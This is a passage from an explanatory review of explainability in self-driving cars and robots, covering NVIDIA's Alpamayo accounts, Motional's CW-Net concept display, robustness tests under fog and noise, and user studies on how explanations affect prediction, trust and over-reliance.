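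Alpamayo 2 Super also outputs short decisions such as "yield" or "stop". In a guide for developers, NVIDIA suggests that a conventional planner could use such a decision to plan its own path, and that an evaluator could check whether Alpamayo's path matches its decision. A car that ran both planners would need a rule for choosing between their paths. For example, it could use Alpamayo's path only if that path matches the decision and leaves enough room to stop, and the conventional planner's path otherwise. The check on stopping distance is the more valuable of the two, because if the model misses the van, its decision could be "keep speed" and its path could match that decision perfectly.

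The decisions are not accurate enough to rely on alone. NVIDIA compared them with the correct labels on 94,000 clips. It divided the number of cases where the model and the label both gave a decision by the number where either did. The result was about 74% for steering and for lane choice, but 62% for speed, which includes stopping for a van.

### Motional's planner and its concepts

Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) first described the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a system from Motional and MIT, in a preprint. *Nature* published the paper on 2 September 2026 as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

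To build CW-Net, the researchers start with an existing neural planner, whose earlier layers summarise the camera and lidar data and whose last layers choose a path. Between these layers they insert a network that scores concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last layers must use those scores to choose the path, and a screen displays the concepts as the car drives. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and to copy the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

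The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi, with a safety driver at the wheel. They used an early experimental planner with known gaps, so the faults they found may not exist in Motional's current cars.

In one case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The screen displayed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. This explanation was wrong about the road, but it accurately reported the planner's reason for stopping, which is what an engineer needs. It pointed to a problem in how the planner recognised stopped vehicles, and Tomov reports that the researchers eventually fixed it. A model trained to write plausible explanations might have given the cone as the reason, as the driver did.

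In another case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was reacting to the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts indicated that it was not. The planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car. A record of the car's movements would not have revealed this, because it would have looked like good driving. After learning what had happened, the driver was more careful around the cyclist.

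The researchers also ran larger online studies in which non-experts saw simulations of real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved the participants' predictions of what the car would do.

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the planner acts only on the concepts. This doesn't guarantee that the labels fully describe what the planner responds to, since a score may carry other information. For instance, the network might learn to score "approaching stopped vehicle" at 0.93 for a van and 0.97 for a cone, and the last layers could treat the two differently even though the screen would display the same concept for both.

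### The stopped van in both systems

In the scene with the van and the cone, suppose both systems stop the car. Alpamayo might write "Stop because a delivery van is blocking the lane ahead." CW-Net would display "approaching stopped vehicle". Each group could use these outputs in different ways:

| Who | Alpamayo's sentence | CW-Net's concept |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Search for other clips with blocked lanes and compare the paths | Change the score, rerun the planner and see what it does |
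| Testers approving the car | Check whether the account, decision and path agree in many scenes | Compare the scores with labelled scenes, and check that a high score makes the car stop |
| Testers investigating a crash | Form an initial theory and test it by replaying the images | Read which scores the planner used, moment by moment |
| Users | Learn what is in the way | Learn what the planner is reacting to, and notice when it is wrong |

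Alpamayo's sentence is more informative than CW-Net's concepts. It can identify the object as a delivery van, and it could describe something unusual, such as a worker waving traffic through. CW-Net can display only concepts that somebody has already labelled. If a fallen tree blocks the road and there is no concept for it, the planner must treat the tree as something else or fail to react.

CW-Net's output is better for a crash investigator because its log, like Uber's in the Tempe crash, would record in traffic terms the intermediate results that the planner used. Alpamayo's log would contain a clearer sentence, but the investigator would first have to find out whether that sentence affected the driving.

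### Changing the reason to see whether the car follows

To find out whether a stated reason produced an action, researchers can change the reason or the scene and see whether the action changes with it. For Alpamayo's sentence about the van, there are three useful tests:

- Edit the van out of the images but leave the cone. If the car still stops in the same place, it did not need the van in order to stop.
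- Leave the images alone, replace the sentence with "Keep speed because the lane ahead is clear", and have the action expert plan again. If the path stays the same, the sentence did not determine it.
- Replace the sentence with meaningless filler of the same length. If the path is just as good, any benefit of writing the sentence came from the extra computation and not from its meaning.

Editing the van out of the images cannot show whether the sentence affects the path, because both depend on the images. If both change, the new sentence may have changed the path, or the missing van may have changed each separately. Only rewriting the sentence while keeping the images the same can distinguish between these explanations.

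Rewriting the sentence can create a contradiction that will have been very rare in the training data, such as a visible van paired with a sentence about a clear lane. The result may then show only how the model handles contradictions. Researchers should also try milder changes and repeat them in many scenes. Suppose the car stops in 100 scenes with a van, and a rewritten sentence makes it drive on in 30 of them. The sentence clearly has some influence, but an investigator couldn't assume that it caused the stop in a particular crash.

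With CW-Net, an engineer can set the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and rerun the last layers. The images affect the planner's decision only through scores like this one, so this test is more direct.

However, making a car's explanations faithful can make the car less safe. If rewriting a sentence could make Alpamayo drive into a van that its cameras can see, the sentence would pass the test of faithfulness, but the car would be dangerous. The direct route from the images to the path protects the car when the sentence is wrong, but it also means that nobody can rely on the sentence as an explanation. A planner that has to work through its stated concepts cannot react to anything they leave out, so it needs an independent backup like the emergency system that stopped for the cyclist. Combining such a planner with a backup seems the better arrangement, since testers can evaluate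 an emergency brake separately.

### What happened in fog, noise and darkness

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, tested the first Alpamayo model by disturbing its camera images. They altered each of 1,996 driving clips in eight ways: random noise at four strengths, darkness, extra brightness, light fog and dense fog. For each of the 15,968 altered clips, they compared the model's stated reasons and planned path with those for the original clip.

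The model's stated reason changed in 34% of cases, counting a difference of even one word as a change. In one example, it changed from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to staying in the lane because nothing needed attention. The two paths deviated by an average of 21.8 metres when the stated reason changed and 4.1 metres when it did not.

Each of these distances is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between the two paths at the 64 points, so it is much larger than the typical gap. Two paths that are one metre apart at every point have a deviation of √64 = 8 metres. A deviation of 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. The deviation averages about 10 metres over all the clips, which could not be an ordinary gap because the original and altered paths are each only about 2 metres on average from the human driver's.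 The researchers call any deviation above 5 metres unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but a 5-metre deviation corresponds to a typical gap of about 60 centimetres.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the account and changes in the path. This comes from eight points, each the average over all the clips for one disturbance. Four of the disturbances are the same kind of noise at different strengths. A stronger disturbance changes more accounts and more paths, so it isn't surprising that the averages rise together. For an engineer looking at one clip, the relevant figure is the correlation across individual clips, which was 0.53. At that level, whether the account changed explains about 28% of the variation in how far the path moved.

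Neither correlation shows that the model's stated reasons caused the path it chose. If fog hides the vehicle ahead, the language model may stop mentioning it and the action expert may stop slowing down for it, without either affecting the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link is correlational.

Some of the link may come from randomness in the software, which picks words partly at random and then draws the random noise from which the path starts. The researchers reset the random-number generator before each run, but they don't mention resetting it between the account and the path. If the altered account has more or fewer words, the path would normally start from different noise, and it could change even if the action expert ignored the account. The results in darkness fit this possibility. The deviation exceeded 5 metres in 52% of the clips, yet the average distance from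 the human driver's path grew by only 5 centimetres. Many paths had changed without getting worse, as they would if the software had simply drawn another reasonable path. Starting both paths from the same noise would settle whether the noise contributed to the link.

The researchers also ran the model without letting it write an account. Averaged over the original images and all eight disturbances, the error was 2.33 metres without the account and 2.06 metres with it, nearly 12% lower. The improvement was largest for lane changes. This is good evidence that writing an account helps Alpamayo plan, but the model also did more computation when it wrote one. The researchers suggest filler text as a further control but did not test it. They also did not rewrite any accounts, so the experiment does not show whether an account's meaning affects the path.

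### Using an account that may be wrong

Developers can reply that an account doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. For example, an engineer who searches a million clips for blocked lanes only needs the accounts to be right about what is in the scene. In its guide, NVIDIA argues that an account next to each path makes it easier to find difficult clips, compare a car's network with a larger one, and work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. NVIDIA also uses the accounts in safety validation.

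*Lost in Fog* provides some evidence that a change in a model's explanation can serve as an alarm for large deviations. Among the clips that triggered the alarm, 83% had a deviation above 5 metres, compared with 44% of all the altered clips. A reviewer with time for only a few hundred clips would therefore find many more large deviations by starting with the flagged ones. However, the alarm missed 35% of the large deviations, and under the strongest noise it also went off in 27% of the clips without one.

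But engineers running such a test already have both paths and can measure the deviation directly. The account adds a clue about the cause, for instance by no longer mentioning the vehicle ahead once the image is altered. On the road there is no undisturbed image to compare against, so the alarm would have to work differently, perhaps by detecting when the account changes suddenly but the scene does not. The researchers propose this but have not tested it. They also found that the model wrote phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" just as confidently when the images were corrupted. A developer can allow for that, but a passenger reading the sentence on a screen has no reason to doubt it.

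NVIDIA also uses Alpamayo 2 Super to write accounts for new training clips, and expects this to cut the work from months to days. On 8,000 clips, these accounts scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' accounts, compared with 0.450 for a general-purpose model of about the same size. The guide gives the same two figures for answering questions about a scene, so one pair may be a copying error. Even if both pairs are right, they measure how well the model describes driving, not whether engineers who read the descriptions find more faults or fix them faster.

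The best evidence from actual debugging is Motional's case of the car that stopped for a vehicle that was not there, but it only partly supports the developers' reply, because that explanation came from a concept the planner had to use. It seems right to treat Alpamayo's sentences as hypotheses and test them, as Atrey and colleagues recommended for saliency maps. A developer who tests a wrong sentence loses an afternoon, but an investigator who accepts one may close the case with the fault still in the fleet. To replay the decision, the investigator would also need the random noise from which the path started, because the same images can lead to a different path on the next run.

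## Helping users predict what a robot or car will do

A passenger or warehouse worker often has only seconds to decide whether to let a machine continue. Researchers have tested several ways to help such people predict what the machine will do and where it is likely to go wrong. Some of the explanations people liked did not help them.

### Asking a robot when it stops

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, describe software that lets a robot answer questions such as "When do you stop?" about its own controller. It works roughly like this:

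1. The software watches the controller run and records each state and the action that followed.
2. From these records it builds a model of which actions the controller takes in which states, and what happens next.
3. When someone asks when the robot stops, the software separates the states in which it stopped from those in which it did not.
4. It describes every state with predicates, which are yes-or-no statements in ordinary words, such as "a person is ahead".
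5. It looks for the shortest logical formula that is true whenever the robot stopped and false whenever it did not. A standard procedure, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, does this by merging descriptions that differ in only one predicate.
6. It turns the formula into a sentence with a template.

Suppose a warehouse robot has three predicates: a person is ahead, the robot is carrying a shelf, and the aisle is narrow. The records contain all eight combinations:

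| Person ahead | Carrying a shelf | Narrow aisle | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Stopped |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stopped |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stopped |
| Yes | No | No | Continued |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Continued |

Written out in full, the rule for stopping is:

(person and shelf and narrow) or (person and shelf and not narrow) or (person and not shelf and narrow)

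The two brackets with both a person and a shelf differ only in aisle width, so they merge into "person and shelf". The two with both a person and a narrow aisle differ only in the shelf, so they merge into "person and narrow". The robot then answers, "I stop when a person is ahead and I am carrying a shelf, or when a person is ahead and the aisle is narrow." A worker can infer that an empty robot in a wide aisle will not stop for anyone, so the worker has to step aside there.

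The answer depends on what the records contain. Suppose the robot was carrying a shelf every time it met a person. If the software can assign either stopping or continuing to combinations it has never seen, the shortest formula that fits is "a person is ahead", so the robot would answer, "I stop when a person is ahead." This agrees with every record but could get a worker hurt, because the robot may not stop when it isn't carrying a shelf.

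Hayes and Shah demonstrated the method on a robot moving around a grid, the cart-pole balancing exercise and a robot that inspects parts. The controllers included conditional logic, a table of learned values and a deep neural network. In each case people had to supply the predicates and the words for them. If the warehouse robot also stops on wet floors and nobody has written a predicate for wet floors, some of its stops will have exactly the same description as cases where it continued, and no formula will separate them. Adding every predicate that might matter is impractical because the worst-case work for *n* predicates grows roughly as 3ⁿ/ln *n*, which is about 25 for three predicates and more than a billion for 20.

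*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extends the approach to teams of robots that act separately. Each robot records only its own tasks, and the team has no shared clock. Suppose robot 2 clears rubble and then lifts a victim with robot 4, while robot 3 puts out a fire elsewhere. The records show that the clearing came before the lift, but not whether the fire was out by then. The software would therefore tell an operator that the lift requires both robots 2 and 4, that the rubble must be cleared first, and that the fire *may* need to be out. In two small user studies, people answered questions about the robots significantly more accurately with these explanations.

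Fixed templates produce stiff sentences, so Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use a language model instead. They fit a decision tree to the robot's behaviour, take the branches that apply in the current state, and ask the language model to explain the action from those. In 20 cases where a simulated rescue robot's next move was ambiguous, an expert judged that 90% of the explanations identified its search strategy. Without the branches, the language model almost never identified it. The explanations helped people predict the robot's next actions about as well as explanations from a human expert did. But readers struggled to notice invented facts in the explanations, and fluent sentences probably make these harder to notice than stiff ones would.

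### Showing people the moments that matter

A robot that waits for questions is little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, therefore select situations and show people what the controller does in them. They look for states in which the choice of action matters a great deal, much as VIPER does when it copies a network into a tree. A state is critical if

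max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

The maximum and the average are over all the available actions, and *t* is a threshold that the developer chooses. In the VIPER calculation, when the example car was 30 metres from the stopped vehicle and travelling at 20 m/s, the teacher's estimates were −2 for braking, −6 for steering and −60 for continuing. The average is −22.7, so the difference is 20.7. With 200 metres of clear road, the estimates were 0 for continuing and −1 for braking or steering, so the difference is 0.7. If *t* is 10, only the approach to the stopped vehicle is critical.

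For a controller that outputs probabilities, Huang and colleagues offer an alternative based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Low entropy marks a critical state. The entropy is 0.11 if the car brakes with probability 0.98 and takes each of two other actions with probability 0.01, and 1.10 if all three actions are equally likely. This method works only if training has rewarded the controller for acting randomly where the choice makes no difference. Otherwise the controller may settle on one action even on an empty road, and every state will look critical.

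Both formulas find the states that the *controller* treats as critical, and users have to compare those states with their own judgement. In one of the paper's examples, a car treats red lights, pedestrians on crossings and empty crossings as critical. One person might refuse to ride because there is no reason to stop at an empty crossing. Another might accept the ride but watch for people crossing elsewhere, since none of the scenes showed this. Uber's software had a related gap in Tempe, where the woman was crossing away from a crosswalk.

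However, it is hard to notice what is missing from a set of pictures. In a first study, 72 people either saw hand-picked critical states from the game Pong or just read that the controller wins 95% of the time. People's trust fell sharply when the pictures included a wrong move, but not significantly when an important situation was missing. Almost half of those who had seen only correct moves still said they would take over in a situation much like one they had watched the controller handle.

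The main study used two neural networks that steer a car past slower traffic in a simulator. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the less trained network failed in some simple situations that the other could handle. The researchers recorded 10,000 time steps for each network, sorted the most critical tenth into ten groups of similar scenes, and picked the most critical scene from each group. Sixty participants saw either these ten scenes, a one-minute recording, or randomly chosen scenes. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine test situations, seven of them critical.

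Only the people who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse network than from the better one. This is useful because it would have been hard to tell the two apart from their crash rates alone. But across the seven critical situations, these people were less likely than the other groups to take over from either network, so seeing the scenes also made them more willing to rely on the worse one. Participants were rating pictures, so the study doesn't establish whether they would have taken the wheel in time.

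### What a car should say before it brakes

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, measured how 64 students drove in a simulator with a car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard a voice say "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard nothing.

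Drivers who heard only that the car was braking did worst, drifting over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" encourages drivers to leave the driving to the car, even though the car controls only the brakes. "Obstacle ahead" on its own made no difference compared with silence. The better driving reported for it in the abstract is only in comparison with "Car is braking".

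Drivers accepted the system more readily when it gave a reason, and they liked "Obstacle ahead" best. The combined message made them the most anxious. (The paper contradicts itself about which end of its anxiety scale is positive, so this finding depends on the researchers' reading of the scale.) A car maker that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would probably have rejected the combined message, even though it went with the safest driving.

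The evidence for the safety result is weak. Each group had 16 people, and of six measures of safe driving, including collisions and speeding, only drifting differed significantly. If the six were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that strong in at least one of them about 6% of the time. In addition, drifting measures how well people steer, which is only indirect evidence of whether they know what the car will do.

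The timing of an explanation matters as well as its content. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan says in DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that explanations increase trust only when they come before the car acts. EASA similarly wants crews to hear about important actions in advance. For a user who may have to step in, having time to object is a more important reason for an early message than increased trust.

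### Teammates who had no time to read

A person who works alongside a robot has a task of their own, and reading an explanation takes attention away from it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested this in the computer game Minecraft. A person and a simulated robot had to build a house of 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The robot collected and made materials, while the person could also collect them and did all the building. Depending on the condition, the screen displayed nothing about the robot's reasoning, a short phrase about its current decision, or its decision tree with the active branches highlighted. (The researchers wrote the trees by hand as stand-ins for learned ones.)

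In the first experiment, 48 people only watched the game. Every two minutes the researchers blanked the screen and asked them questions. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand what the robot was doing, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house. The researchers classed 13 as novices and 17 as experts, based on how fast they had built it alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrases than with no explanation. The tree did not help them, although it had only two levels of questions. Experts took longer with explanations than without, and longer still when the screen also showed the robot's guess about what they were doing. The researchers think the experts could already predict what a cooperative robot would do, so the display only distracted them.

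The tree was therefore the best explanation for people who had time to stop and think, but one of the worst for people who were busy. This supports giving detailed explanations during training and short ones during work. But the groups were small, and the researchers noticed the division into novices and experts only after collecting the data. Another team should repeat the comparison with groups chosen in advance.

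Experts and novices both rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, even though the tree slowed the experts down. A developer relying only on a questionnaire would have recommended the tree to everyone.

### Passengers' questions and wrong answers

Passengers usually have more time than drivers or teammates, and they can ask questions. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) let 17 people question what they believed was a driverless car, while a researcher typed the answers. The participants asked more than 300 questions, mostly after crashes and near-crashes. They wanted to know what had happened and what such cars can do in general, and they challenged decisions they disagreed with.

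In a second study, 83 people watched videos with no explanation, a written explanation, a chatbot that answered questions, or both the written explanation and the chatbot. The median score on a quiz about the videos was 56.7 with no explanation, 58.3 with the chatbot alone, and 65.1 with the written explanation, whether or not people also had the chatbot. Participants in the first study had often struggled to ask comprehensive questions, which may be why the chatbot alone raised scores so little. People using a robot with Hayes and Shah's method would probably have the same problem, so the robot should state its most important rules before taking questions.

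The benefit of the written explanation is less impressive than the quiz results suggest, because the researchers drew the explanations and the quiz from the same expert descriptions of the videos. People who read an explanation had therefore already seen many of the answers. The quiz also tested whether people knew what had happened, not whether they could predict what the car would do next.

The videos came from ordinary cars with human drivers. After watching six crashes and near-crashes, every participant wrongly answered that driverless cars cannot recognise a stopped vehicle ahead. They had based this expectation on human drivers' mistakes. Choosing dramatic scenes can mislead users about ordinary ones, and choosing critical states carries the same risk.

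Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, examined what happens when a car drives well but gives poor explanations. In an online experiment, 232 people watched simulated drives, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations. In one scene, the car brakes for a pedestrian. One version gives this correct explanation, another says the car is braking for a cyclist, and the third says it is merging right because of a cyclist.

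| Explanation | People who would rely on the car | Confidence in its driving, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37% | 5.2 |
| Wrong reason | 24% | 3.7 |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 16% | 2.8 |

It seems reasonable for a passenger to worry about a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist, although Kaufman and colleagues find the lower confidence surprising because the driving never changed. The passenger can't tell whether the fault is in the explanation or in the car's recognition, and in Tempe a wrong label contributed to a death. If the explanation comes from a separate program that has no influence on the driving, the worry is misplaced and the car maker has made a good car look bad. If it reports what the planner used, as Motional's concept display does, the passenger has noticed an error that could affect the driving.

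People may have been unusually alert to these errors because they could see the pedestrian on the screen and each watched all three versions of a scene. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts tended to miss mistakes in explanations and believe the system anyway. Every version in the experiment included an explanation, so it does not establish that correct explanations helped.

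### Trust, prediction and intervention

These studies ask people whether they trust a machine, whether they understand it and whether they would take over, and the answers can conflict. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that appropriate reliance means telling a system's right answers from its wrong ones and acting accordingly. A driver who trusts the car completely and one who never trusts it both rely on it inappropriately, because neither distinguishes between situations.

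Even when an explanation helps a driver make more correct decisions, it can lead to more crashes. Suppose a car can handle 90 out of 100 difficult approaches and will crash in the other 10 unless the driver takes over. Without an explanation, the driver takes over in 6 of the 10 and, unnecessarily, in 9 of the 90. With an explanation, the driver takes over in 3 of the 10 and 2 of the 90. The number of correct decisions rises from 87 to 91, and the driver probably reports more trust and less stress, but the number of crashes rises from 4 to 7. Researchers should therefore report needless and missed takeovers separately.

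They also need to measure when people intervene. The example car needs about 56 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If it fails to react to a lorry 100 metres ahead, the driver has about 1.5 seconds to start braking. If the lorry is only 65 metres ahead, the driver has 0.3 seconds, which is too short for anyone who did not already expect the failure. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) uses a simulator to measure separately how quickly drivers respond, how safely they then drive and how they feel about it.

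Other studies still count trust as a benefit in itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tests whether people can find the cause of an agent's failures, which is a demanding and useful measure. But it also predicts that people who receive its explanations will trust the agent more, even though a good explanation of a failure might make them trust it less.

### When explanations make people accept mistakes

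The clearest evidence of this problem comes from research on people judging advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. This may be because a reason of any kind makes an answer seem better considered. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

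Something similar happened in *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), where a home healthcare robot contradicted what a family member remembered. Participants tended to side with the robot, which is a mistake only when its record is wrong, and usually assumed that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. They were not noticeably more cautious when the robot was more transparent about its performance.

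*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found in a simulator that people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. A driver reassured by a week of sensible explanations may therefore be looking elsewhere when the car makes its first serious mistake. Explanations are only one of several things that can produce this kind of trust, since Uber's operator in Tempe stopped watching the road without them.

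Relying too little on a system can also cause harm. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes drone operators who must judge alerts about attacks such as jamming. An operator who ignores a genuine alert can lose the drone, while one who believes a false alert abandons the mission unnecessarily. The study compares conversational explanations with dashboard explanations because earlier research had not settled whether talking to the system helps operators think or just makes the system more persuasive.

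### Designs that encourage people to check

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the system's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A driver who hears "Braking for the stopped vehicle ahead" can check by looking through the windscreen. A warehouse worker who reads "Waiting: person in aisle 4" may have to walk there to check, and will probably believe the message instead. A small camera image beside the message would make checking easier.

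This works for mistakes in what a machine does or says, but a machine usually gives no sign that it has missed something. *Trusting the Tool* calls the human errors that result "errors of omission". For example, a car that has not detected a pedestrian would drive on without alerting the driver. It could display everything it has detected, so that a driver might notice that a person on the road is missing from the screen. But drivers would have to keep comparing the screen with the road, and each check would take their eyes off the road.

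Another approach is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it also reduces over-reliance. It could suit drone operators, who could classify an alert themselves before reading the system's classification, but it would not help a driver who has 1.5 seconds to act. The drone study also mentions tutorials that show a system's limits, which drivers could take before driving.

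A car maker could combine these ideas in a short training exercise. The user would watch recordings that pause just before a critical moment, predict whether the car will handle the situation, and then see what it did. The developers could choose some scenes with Huang and colleagues' formula, but they would have to add known failures themselves, because the formula may miss a dangerous situation if the controller never learned that it was dangerous. The exercise would also measure how well each user predicts the car. If the car fails in 10% of the scenes, a user who always predicts success would be right 90% of the time, so the share of failures a user predicts matters more than overall accuracy.

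Motional's safety driver had a similar experience by accident, when they learned that a system other than the planner was stopping the car for a cyclist. This example covers only one driver and one fault, but the explanation reduced the driver's trust specifically in the situation where the planner was unreliable.

Users would also need to repeat the exercise after some software updates. After Waymo's release of 20 August 2025, some of its cars did not wait properly for school buses. A parent who had watched the cars wait properly all spring would have had good reason to expect the same that autumn.
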